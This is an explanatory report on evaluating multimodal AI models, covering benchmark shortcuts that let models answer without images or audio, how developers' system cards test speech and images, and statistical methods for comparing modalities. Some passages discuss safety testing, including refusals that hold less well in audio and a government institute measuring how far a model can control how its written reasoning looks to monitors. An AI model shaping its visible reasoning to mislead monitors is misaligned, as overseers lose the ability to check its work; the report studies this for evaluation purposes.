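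Models can answer some multimodal benchmark questions correctly without seeing the images or videos. In VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, which asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B answered every question in a five-option task about volume correctly without the images, because the task had a fixed layout.

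A model trained on the questions alone can score well by exploiting such patterns. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had trained on about 573,000 questions in the same style and the radiologists had not, so the comparison is a poor measure of medical skill, but it shows how much the wording and answer options revealed about the correct answers.

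### Blind scores and chance

A blind baseline is a model's score with the image or sound removed, which shows how well it can do from the text alone. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, measured this baseline for 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. They had already checked whether the questions needed their images, and removed or revised those that didn't.

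The models answered 11,102 of 31,248 questions correctly (35.5%) with images and 6,570 (21.0%) without them, a drop of 14.5 percentage points. For ten models, details such as the format of the options differed between the two runs. For six models whose recorded questions and options matched, the drop was 16.8 points.

Whether 21% is high depends on the score expected from guessing. A guesser has a 25% chance on a question with four options and one right answer. If one or more of the four options can be right and the model must pick exactly the right set, there are 15 possible answers, so the chance is under 7%. For an open question, it is close to zero. Han and colleagues mix all three formats and give no overall chance rate, so the average model probably scored above chance, but by an unknown margin. Gemini 4 Argon's blind score of 31.4% would beat chance even if every question had four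 options and one right answer.

In the blind attempts, only 9.2% of responses said that an image was missing and gave no answer. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 51.2% for Grok 4.7. The prompt instructed the models to answer and did not offer a way to decline, so the low overall rate doesn't prove that they failed to detect the missing image.

These differences distort the blind scores because a withheld answer counts as wrong. GPT-6 Astra withheld an answer for this reason on 48.0% of the questions and scored 19.9% overall, so it got about 38% of the remaining questions right. It may have attempted the easier ones, but its blind score probably still understates what it could score from the text if it always guessed.

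Asking a model to guess can also lower its score. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. It did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that a model answering as if it had the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. The instruction might also have made GPT-5.1 reason less thoroughly. Either way, a blind baseline depends on the prompt, so testing with only one prompt may miss some shortcuts.

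Some tests do have low blind baselines. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. Repeated attempts helped separate luck from leaked answers. Astra passed 67 tasks blind at least once in three attempts, but only four of them every time. Many of the other 63 had only two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. A model that answers "no" blind has an even chance of being right, however detailed its explanation.

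### Are audio models listening?

Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues replaced the recordings in their audio benchmark, *MMAU* (2024), with random noise to test whether models were using the audio. The scores of MuLLaMa and SALMONN barely changed, while those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct fell sharply.

A model's score can stay the same without the sound because the text is enough to answer the questions, or because the model could hardly use the sound in the first place. MuLLaMa and SALMONN scored only 31% and 33% with the real recordings, when guessing would score 26%, so their scores had little room to fall. The unchanged scores therefore don't show that the questions gave away their answers.

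Stronger models also keep much of their score without the audio. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight models the questions from three audio benchmarks but not the recordings. On MMAU, the average score fell from 68.6% to 44.6%, still above the 25% expected by chance. One question asks for the source of "the moo sound", which a model can answer from the word "moo".

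Foo and colleagues report that models kept 60% to 72% of their scores, depending on the benchmark. These percentages overstate the leak because they include lucky guesses, and a model that always guessed would keep 100%. If we subtract the chance score from both MMAU averages, the models kept 19.6 of 43.6 points, or 45%.

Training on audio also made models better at answering audio questions without the audio. The text models that the eight audio models were built from averaged 37.4% on MMAU, seven points below the audio models' score without audio. The audio models may have learned common patterns in such questions as well as how to process sound.

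*MMAU-Pro* (2025), a successor benchmark, had reached the more favourable conclusion that its questions contain few useful language cues, because Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 52.2% with the recordings to 30.6% with noise. Foo and colleagues found that the same model scored 39.3% on the multiple-choice questions when they left the audio out. Noise may therefore confuse a model as well as removing information, in which case the score with noise would understate how well the model can do from the text alone. The two figures don't cover exactly the same questions, which may explain some of the difference. Even with a large drop, many questions could still be answerable without the audio, since the drop shows only that the sound helps on the others.

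### Filtering out the questions that text can answer

Benchmark designers can use text-only models to find and discard questions that can be answered without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduces MMStar, a benchmark built this way from 22,401 questions in six existing benchmarks. The researchers gave the questions to eight text-only models and kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these.

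Text-only models scored at or below chance on the filtered benchmark, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had used some of the same models to filter the questions. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 12.2%, half the chance rate, also suggests that it often declined to answer.

Brown and colleagues provide a more independent check. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four-fifths of a benchmark and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested it on every question. The average probability it gave to the right option rose from 24.2% to 29.5% on MMStar, and from 25.5% to 39.1% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. An ordinary blind test would have given the two benchmarks similar scores, even though MMStar has far fewer text patterns that a model can learn to use to predict the answers.

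Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* from MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. Four text-only models tried each question ten times, and the researchers dropped any question that at least three models answered correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts removed 70 of those. The researchers also raised the number of options from four to ten and made a second version in which the whole question appears in a screenshot or photo.

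With ten options, GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of this. If GPT-4o knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, its four-option score implies

k + (1 − k) × 0.249 = 0.647,

so k is 0.53. With ten options, where guessing scores 12.8%, it should then have scored about 59%. The extra five-point loss suggests that the new options were harder to rule out than the old ones.

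Without images, later models still answered nearly half of the questions that passed the filter. Asadi and colleagues tested three models on the 1,730 questions in their four-option form. GPT-5.1 got 829 right (48%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 (50%) and Gemini 3 Pro 772 (45%). A filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering can answer, and these later models are more capable. The questions had also been public for some time, so some may have been in the models' training data.

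Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly blind, which left 428. Chance would account for much of this three-quarters cut, so it doesn't prove that all the removed questions were flawed. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions.

The procedure also leaves only questions on which every model's blind guess was wrong, so scores on them are too low. On MicroVQA, a five-option test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered sets only to compare the models that were used to make them.

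### When the picture is enough

A model can also answer some multiple-choice items without reading the question, by picking the only option that appears in the picture. Suppose the question asks what the beekeeper is holding and the options are a smoker, a violin, an umbrella and a ladder, but only the smoker is in the photograph. To prevent this, the photograph should contain all four objects.

In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of leak in 23 visual question benchmarks. They swapped in the image, the question or both from another item and kept the original answer options. This gives the model a normal-looking input, whereas a blank image might produce odd behaviour. Their main results come from a majority vote of three open models.

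Going by overall scores, only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the right image and the right question. Even on these, one correct input could be enough to raise scores on particular types of question. One of the four was COCO, which tests object recognition. On its questions about relative location, the models scored 54% with the right question and the wrong image, compared with 32% when both were wrong. On most of the other benchmarks, one correct input raised even the overall score. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, the models scored 35 points higher with the right question and the wrong image than with both wrong. On the Chinese version of MMBench, a general test, they scored 80% with both inputs right and 70% with the right image and the wrong question.

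Two of the four benchmarks, POPE and MME, ask yes-or-no questions about each picture, where the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to another. These opposite answers are meant to ensure that a model that ignores the picture or the question gets one answer right and its counterpart wrong, and so scores no better than chance.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts often created image-only ones, citing MMStar and MMMU-Pro as examples. They mostly compare different benchmarks, so their results can't show that the repairs caused the image-only shortcuts. MMMU and MMMU-Pro come closer to a before-and-after comparison. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Cambrian-1, the advantage from the question alone fell from 10 points on MMMU to 2 on MMMU-Pro, while the advantage from the image alone went from 4 to 3. For that model, the repair removed most of the text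 shortcut without making the image shortcut worse.

Tests of whether models recognise unanswerable questions provide a clearer case. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that the designers of one such test set made questions unanswerable by masking parts of the pictures. The masks left visible traces, so a simple classifier could perfectly separate the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones using the pictures alone.

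A correct answer that a model could reach from the image alone is better evidence of vision than one it could reach from the text alone, because the model has at least recognised something in the picture. But it has not shown that it can find what a particular question refers to, which is what most users need.

### What a high blind baseline hides

Let b be the share of questions a model can answer without the image, and v the share of the others that it answers by using the image. Its score is

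b + (1 − b)v.

Suppose two models have v of 40% and 60%. They score 40% and 60% if no question leaks its answer, but 70% and 80% if half of the questions do. The gap is then half as large, so a tester would need about three times as many questions to detect it reliably. Differences in knowledge can hide the gap completely. A model with b = 60% and v = 40% scores 76%, and so does one with b = 40% and v = 60%.

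Foo and colleagues' MMAU results include a similar case. The last column estimates v as each model's gain from sound divided by the share of questions it got wrong without sound.

| Model | With sound | Without sound | Gain | Estimated v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 14.1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.8 | 48.7 | 26.1 | 51% |
| DeSTA-2.5 | 65.2 | 28.1 | 37.1 | 52% |

Audio-Flamingo-3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would tie on a leaderboard, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gained almost twice as much from the sound. DeSTA-2.5 scored about ten points lower than either and gained the most. These estimates are rough because they count lucky guesses as answers from text and cover a different set of questions for each model. Audio-Flamingo-3 may also use the audio well on questions it could already answer from the text, but the test can't measure that.

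*Science Edge Evaluation* shows more of this variation. The gap between its best and worst models was 38.6 points with images and 18.5 without, so much of the difference came from how well the models used the images. But Intern-S1 Pro scored 16.3% with images and 15.6% without, so its score hardly measures its vision.

Leaks can also make training look more successful than it was. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions written with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without, so much of the gain may not reflect better spatial perception. After they removed the 54% of test questions that were easiest to predict from answer patterns, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without. On the full test, the trained model scored 12.4 points higher with video than without. The targeted removal widened this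 gap to 16.7 points, while removing as many questions at random left it unchanged.

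## Which modalities do developers and regulators test?

When an AI company releases a major model, it often publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and which safeguards it added. The company uses these tests to decide whether the model is safe to release. Tests that leave out a form of input can miss risks as well as skills. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o was an early and detailed account of how a company tests a model that accepts text, images, audio and video.

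### Turning text tests into speech

OpenAI already had many written tests and the software to mark them. To reuse them for GPT-4o, it converted the questions to speech with its voice synthesiser, Voice Engine, and usually marked only the words of the spoken reply.

The card notes that equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and that a synthesiser loses any meaning a text conveys through spacing or symbols. OpenAI left out or rewrote such tasks because it thought people were unlikely to dictate them to a voice assistant. It used only 12 of MMLU's 57 subjects and excluded those with heavy mathematical or scientific notation. The spoken test was therefore less mathematical than the original, and OpenAI warns against comparing its scores with published ones.

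A model can also answer wrongly because the speech synthesiser mispronounced a term, so S3-Bench checked the pronunciation of technical terms by hand.

Synthetic voices may not represent the people who will use the model. OpenAI tested one kind of variation, accent, by having Voice Engine imitate 27 English speakers from many countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with these voices than with three of OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 30 voices read written sentences fluently, so the test left out the varied intonation and background noise of real conversations.

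Because OpenAI marked the transcript, GPT-4o could also add background noise or sound effects to a correct answer and still get full marks.

### Does safety training carry over to speech?

OpenAI used the same method to check whether GPT-4o refused harmful requests as reliably in speech as in text. The model avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time with text and 93% with audio. It complied with harmless requests 81% of the time with text and 82% with audio. OpenAI concluded that the safety training had carried over well to speech.

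Unsafe replies rose from 5% with text to 7% with speech, an increase of two-fifths. That difference could easily be chance if each form was tested with 200 requests, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with several thousand. The 93% safety score for speech also comes from clean synthetic audio. It probably describes favourable conditions, since OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behaviour was less reliable when the audio was poor.

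A model may answer factual questions less accurately in audio than in text, even if it refuses the same requests in both. OpenAI ran 22 evaluations of GPT-4o's clinical knowledge, all with typed questions, and wrote that further work was needed to determine whether the results also held for audio. The studies of spoken science questions found that speech models can get many questions wrong that their text predecessors answer correctly.

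### Tests for severe risks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for abilities that could cause severe harm. In 2024 it covered cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to a footnote in the GPT-4o system card, most of these evaluations focused on text and vision. The section reporting the evaluations describes them as tests of text capabilities, with audio added for persuasion. The two descriptions differ slightly on images, but audio played a small part in both.

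Text suits some of these subjects. In the cybersecurity test, GPT-4o had to find hidden strings of text in 172 deliberately vulnerable pieces of software, and a spoken version would have made little sense.

OpenAI rated text and voice separately in only one category, persuasion. Text barely reached medium and voice was low, so OpenAI rated the whole category medium. Using the higher rating is right for a risk assessment, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the form that works best.

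OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and its voice with human voices, so the ratings don't show that the model persuaded people better in writing than in speech. The written material did better than the human articles in three of twelve cases, though not overall. In the voice study, which surveyed more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, both effects were close to zero.

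Suppose a human article shifts opinion by four points and a human recording shifts it by six. An AI article that matched the human one would also shift opinion by four points, while an AI recording with 78% of the human effect would shift it by 4.7. The AI recording would then be more persuasive than the AI article, even though it was less persuasive than the human recording. The two studies also measured different opinions, so their results can't show which form was more persuasive.

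Human testers covered more modalities than the scored tests did. OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, people who look for harmful or unexpected behaviour. The first group used text and audio, later groups could add images, and the last used live audio and video in the phone app. Their topics included geolocation, identifying people and judging emotions, which all depend on information that ordinary text leaves out. Red teaming can reveal an ability nobody had thought to test, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI turned some of the findings into scored evaluations, including those on speaker identification.

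### What newer cards cover

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests of how often the model responds safely when a user combines text and an image in a request it should not fulfil. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI introduced these image safety tests with ChatGPT Agent and also ran them on GPT-5.2. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both have sections on vision, so the company seems to check image input routinely. But a test of whether a model responds safely to a picture doesn't measure how much the model can work out from it. A model with poor vision could get a high safety score because it can't do what the user wants.

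Some of the Astra card's capability tests use images too. One of its biology question sets includes some questions with pictures, but OpenAI reports a single score for the whole set, so readers can't tell whether pictures help or hinder the model.

Some biology tests already included images in 2025. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published. They counted only sets of questions that software can mark as benchmarks. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three public benchmarks that companies used most, one often paired text with images and another had a section on interpreting figures. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on the figure questions.

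Ho and Berg report that trials measuring how much a model helps people with a task were often text-based, but they were more concerned about the lack of physical laboratory work than the lack of images. They also found no published information on biological risk testing from four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), which is a much larger gap than a missing modality.

The table shows the form of input the models received in some of these tests. "Not stated" means that the card's description of the test does not specify it.

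| Model | Test | Type | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | General knowledge and common sense | Capability | Synthetic speech |
| GPT-4o | Clinical knowledge | Capability | Text |
| GPT-4o | Persuasion | Capability | Text and speech, in separate studies |
| GPT-4o | Harmful requests | Safety | Text and synthetic speech |
| GPT-4o | Identifying speakers and their traits | Safety | Audio |
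| GPT-4o | Exploration by outside red teamers | Both | Text, images, audio and video |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Interpreting biology figures | Capability | Text and images |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | One set of biology questions | Capability | Text, sometimes with an image |
| GPT-6 Astra | Other sets of biology questions | Capability | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Exploiting known software flaws | Capability | Code, program files and written descriptions |
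| GPT-6 Astra | Health conversations | Capability | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful requests with pictures | Safety | Text and images |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed set of adversarial prompts | Safety | Not stated |

Most of the "not stated" tests probably use typed text, since developers have little reason to mention the usual input form in a card. Readers still have to guess, which developers could fix by adding a few words to each test description.

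### Separate models, separate cards

GPT-4o handled every modality in one network, so one system card could cover them all. OpenAI has since split the modalities between models. Roboflow, a computer vision software company, lists GPT-6 Astra as accepting text and images and producing only text, so evaluators could not test Astra alone on audio. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for the voice model GPT-Live-1.1 and the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6.

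This arrangement makes sense for testing individual models, but people may use several together. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, the voice model can hand difficult reasoning and actions to the models and tools paired with it. Suppose a caller agrees to a bank transfer in a frightened voice. The voice model might detect the fear but hand over only the words, and the second model would then approve the transfer. Only a test of the two models together would find this problem, because each could pass its own tests.

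Visual skills can also change quickly between releases. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 사진 이해 점수 71.7%* that GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on OpenAI's own test of image understanding, compared with 47.4% for GPT-6, which was released less than three months earlier. When the technology site TechRadar tried both models on six photo tasks, GPT-6.2 interpreted jokes and family photos in more detail but was about as good as GPT-6 at guessing locations. Six informal tasks are weak evidence, but they suggest that a higher score on one image test doesn't imply an improvement in every visual skill.

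OpenAI rates GPT-6.2's overall risk by subject. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which places both models at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the High level for AI self-improvement. These ratings don't show which forms of input the testers tried, and descriptions of individual tests don't always show this either. For example, the card's descriptions of two new biology evaluations, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), mention research hypotheses and prediction tasks but not images.

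### What official bodies ask for

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to evaluate their models in the modalities relevant to each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and it leaves companies much room to judge which modalities are relevant. A developer could reasonably decide that audio is irrelevant to a model's ability to find software flaws, but would find it harder to defend leaving audio out when assessing whether a model that speaks can manipulate people.

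Government institutes influence testing mainly through the evaluations they run and the methods they publish. The British AI Security Institute's list of elicitation techniques, described earlier, doesn't include changing the modality. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the Institute measured how well the model solved mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, how far it could control what its written reasoning looked like, how readable that reasoning was, and how often users could see a summary of it.

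OpenAI's account of this work doesn't mention images or sound. Text was the obvious choice because the Institute wanted to know whether people could monitor the model's written reasoning. The Institute also had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which was a more pressing gap than the missing modalities.

### Does a text score set an upper limit on risk?

Starting with text is practical because typed questions take little time and money to write, run and mark. Every language model accepts them, so testers can compare models that have no other form of input in common. An institute with a few weeks before a release can also cover more subjects if it doesn't have to prepare recordings and pictures.

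Testers can compare any models that accept images on the same illustrated questions, so comparability is a weaker reason to test only with text than it seems. Ho and Berg value benchmarks as the only biological risk evaluations that people can easily compare across companies and over time. Benchmarks allow this because they have fixed questions and automatic marking, and some of the ones Ho and Berg discuss include images.

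A more ambitious defence is that text scores limit the risk from above. Let s(m) be a model's score on a dangerous task in modality m, and let τ be the score at which a developer would add stronger safeguards. If the model always does best with text, then

s(m) ≤ s(text) for every m,

and a text score below τ means that every other score is below τ too. The developer could then skip the other modalities without missing a dangerous ability.

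Many results fit this assumption. None of the 15 model configurations in IHBench did better with speech than with transcripts, and all 21 models in SEAM did better with music in text notation than with sheet music. The assumption is probably close to true for tasks whose materials are already text, such as source code.

A model's text score is not an upper limit on its performance with images or audio when those inputs carry information that the text lacks. Tests that use typed geography questions or transcripts therefore don't limit how well a model can work out where a photograph was taken or recognise a speaker's voice. On questions about natural recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni's text score was more than 30 points below its speech score.

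The assumption can also fail when both forms carry the same information. GPT-4o, for example, recognised curves much better from plots than from numbers. Combining two forms can raise the score further. On SEAM's graph questions, treating GPT-5's text score as its limit would have underestimated the model by more than 20 points. It scored that much higher with both the table and the drawing, even though it scored lower with the drawing alone than with text.

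A model can score higher on average with text and still do worse with text on some questions. Qwen2.5-Omni did better overall when reasoning questions were typed, but it answered 107 of 1,000 correctly only when it heard them. Some of these were lucky guesses, since many of the questions had only two possible answers. But for a dangerous task, one success in an untested modality could matter more than that modality's lower average.

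Refusals complicate the argument further, because harm requires a model to be both able and willing to help. Let c be the chance that a model can carry out a harmful request and u the chance that it agrees to try. If the two are independent, the chance that it gives harmful help is c × u. Take GPT-4o's rates of unsafe replies, 5% for text and 7% for audio, as values of u, and suppose that the model could do the task 80% of the time from text and 72% from audio. The results are

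text: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040,

audio: 0.72 × 0.07 = 0.050.

In this example, the model is less capable with audio than with text, but the risk is higher. The capability figures are invented, and how often a model complies may depend on the task, so the example shows only that text tests can give the highest capability score and still understate the risk. If safety training works best in text, a text-only safety test will make the model look safer than it is with other inputs.

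Developers can partly separate refusals from a lack of ability by testing a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-6 Astra's biology tests. On other tests, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers and called the result a conservative upper bound on performance. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses ten, its adjusted score is 70. This adjustment doesn't account for questions the model got wrong but might have answered correctly if they had been presented in another form.

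The same card describes its evaluations more generally as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". According to the card, further prompting or training, longer runs, "novel interactions" or different supporting software could reveal more. A change of modality could count as a novel interaction, though the card doesn't list it separately. It is safer to treat a text score as a lower bound unless testers have checked that other forms of input don't work better for the task.

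The value of that check depends on the model's text score. An image test can't raise the rating of a model that has already reached the highest risk level on typed tests, as GPT-6 Astra did in cybersecurity. But if the text score falls just short of a threshold, scoring a few points higher with images or audio could change which safeguards the developer has to apply.

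## How should an evaluation suite cover several modalities?

Text-only tests can miss an ability, and tests with pictures or sound can make a model appear to have one it lacks. An evaluation suite (a group of tests run together) needs to avoid both errors without testing every combination of inputs.

Suppose a heating company wants to test an assistant for its customers. Customers can type, talk, send a photo of the boiler or record the noise it makes, and the assistant can reply in text or speech.

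### From inputs to test questions

Testers should start by listing every input and output of the finished product, which may differ from those of the underlying model. They also need to test the product as a whole, because one of its models may pass only a transcript to another.

They can then list the abilities the assistant needs and check whether the text a customer would normally type could contain the information each ability requires.

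| Ability | Can ordinary text carry the information? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an error code in a table | Yes | The same table as typed text and as an image |
| Following a customer's account of a fault | Yes | The same words typed and spoken |
| Noticing that a flame is the wrong colour | Only if the customer has noticed it | Photos of flames |
| Recognising a failing pump by its noise | No | Recordings of pumps |
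| Hearing that a customer is frightened | No | The same words spoken in different tones |

When text can carry the information in a task, testers can give a model matched versions in text and in another modality to see whether the form of the input matters. They also need tasks whose answers depend on things in a picture or sound that text can't convey.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, has useful rules for native tasks. Each question must be clear, have one answer and require looking at the picture. Ordinary people are given the same wording as the models, and the researchers revise or remove a question if people disagree on the answer or take too long. They don't include a question just because models fail it, and they drop questions that need specialist knowledge. The heating company can't drop those questions, but it can separate the knowledge from the perception.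 One question shows a flame and asks what colour it is, another asks in text what a yellow flame means, and a third shows the flame and asks what the customer should do.

Spoken tasks need clear marking rules too. For IHBench, the benchmark of interrupted customer-service calls, Salimi and colleagues had a language model write the pass criteria for each interruption before any tested model responded. For example, the agent must not acknowledge an "mm-hm" or repeat itself afterwards. OpenAI's audio models met the criteria for such interruptions only 7% to 31% of the time.

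### Controls and what they reveal

A score on photos or recordings doesn't show why a model did well or badly, so testers should add a transcript control, which gives the model the same content as text, and a blind baseline, which withholds the photo or recording. The model's own transcript is often the most informative one to use, as in the experiments that separated copying errors from reasoning errors. For recordings, testers should run the blind baseline both with no audio and with noise in its place, since the two can give different scores.

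A mismatched-signal control supplies the wrong picture or sound. Li and colleagues give the example of earlier models that often answered "yellow" by default when asked the colour of a pictured banana. A test can reveal this only if it includes bananas of another colour, such as green.

The heating company could swap a photo of error code E4 for one of E9 and check that the answer changes. It could also have the customer type "E4" under a photo of E9. The assistant should then point out the conflict. If it doesn't, its answer shows which input it relied on.

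| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Low with the photo, high with a transcript | The model misreads the photo or doesn't use what it reads | Have the model write its own transcript |
| Low with both | The model lacks the knowledge or reasoning, or the transcript omits something | See whether a person can answer from the transcript |
| High with the photo, low with a transcript, at chance when blind | The photo supplies something the transcript lacks | Add the suspected detail to the transcript |
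| High with the photo and high when blind | The wording or options give away the answer | Rewrite the question and run it blind again |
| Same answer after a swap that should change it | The model ignores the photo or can't read it | Ask it to describe the photo |
| High with each input alone, low when it needs both | The model fails to combine them | Have it list the facts before answering |

These are starting points, because two causes can produce the same pattern or cancel each other out.

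### A worked example with 400 matched items

The company writes 400 questions about tables of error codes and gives the assistant each question twice, once as typed text and once as an image of that text.

| | Solved as image | Not solved as image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved as text | 188 | 52 | 240 |
| Not solved as text | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

The assistant scores 240/400 = 60% with text and 208/400 = 52% with images. It solves 260 questions, or 65%, in at least one form. The 188 questions it solved both ways cancel out, so the modality gap is

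(52 − 20)/400 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Another 400 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger set and calculates the uncertainty from the difference on each question. That difference is +1 for the 52 questions solved only as text, −1 for the 20 solved only as images, and 0 for the other 328. Its variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

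72/400 − 0.08² = 0.1736.

The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples, is √(0.1736/400) = 0.0208. The 95% interval is

0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0208,

or from 3.9 to 12.1 points.

Miller wrote these formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, but they work equally well for comparing one model's scores on two forms of input. If the testers treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the margin of error would grow from 4.1 to 6.9 points, and they would need about 2.8 times as many questions to bring it back to 4.1.

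McNemar's test asks whether a gap this large could easily arise by chance. It uses only the 72 questions with different results in the two forms. If the form made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (52 − 20)/√(52 + 20) = 3.77.

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in 10,000 tries, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck.

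With few such questions, the version of the test can matter. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a trial in which 16 patients improved and 6 got worse. The standard version gives a p-value of 0.033 and the "exact" version gives 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.035. In the 9,595 scenarios they calculated, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%.

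All of this assumes the 400 questions are independent. If the company wrote ten questions about each of 40 tables, one badly printed table could spoil ten results. Miller shows how to correct for this and reports that the corrected standard error for one reading test was three times the uncorrected one. A correction that large would widen the company's margin to about 12 points, and the gap would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

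### Did images really help on 20 questions?

The 20 questions solved only as images may reflect an ability that typed tests miss, but a single run in each form can't establish this, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

Suppose the assistant always solves 168 of the questions in both forms, always solves 32 as text but never as images, and never solves 120 in either form. It has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 80 on each attempt, in either form. On average, it will solve 20 of those 80 in both forms, 20 only as text, 20 only as images and 20 in neither form. The totals are then 188, 52, 20 and 140, as in the table, even though images don't help on any question.

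The 65% solved in at least one form is no better as evidence. With two attempts at each question as text, this assistant would solve the 200 questions it always gets right in that form and, on average, 60 of the 80 uncertain ones. That is 260 in total, the same 65%. Testers should therefore compare "solved in at least one form" with two attempts in the same form.

To find out whether images help, the testers can run the 20 questions five more times in each form and ignore the original results, since they used those to pick the questions. If a model had an even chance of answering a question correctly in either form, it would get all five image runs right and all five text runs wrong only once in 1,024 cases. If it needed the image to answer, this result would occur nearly every time.

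Repeated runs also make the gap itself more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In the invented case above, the variance of 0.1736 consists of 0.1 from prediction noise and 0.0736 from data noise. Running every question k times in each form and averaging the results gives

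standard error = √((0.0736 + 0.1/k)/400).

With five runs, the margin shrinks from 4.1 to 3.0 points. Unlimited runs would still leave it at 2.7, because repeating the questions doesn't reduce the data noise. Miller warns against counting five runs of 400 questions as 2,000 independent results, because that would make the margin look too small.

Across many benchmarks, Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the variation in each model's answers to a given question (prediction noise) usually exceeds the variation from the choice of questions (data noise). On a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Running each model repeatedly as well reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

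### Showing that the form makes no difference

Suppose the company improves its assistant and repeats the test with only 100 questions. The assistant solves seven questions only when they are presented as text and six only when they are presented as images. The 1-point gap is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two forms work equally well. The 95% interval runs from −6.1 to 8.1 points, so a substantial gap could remain.

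An equivalence test can support the stronger conclusion that the two forms are equivalent. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual method in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The testers first choose a margin m, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. They then test separately whether the data rule out a gap above +m and a gap below −m. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the two forms are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −m and +m.

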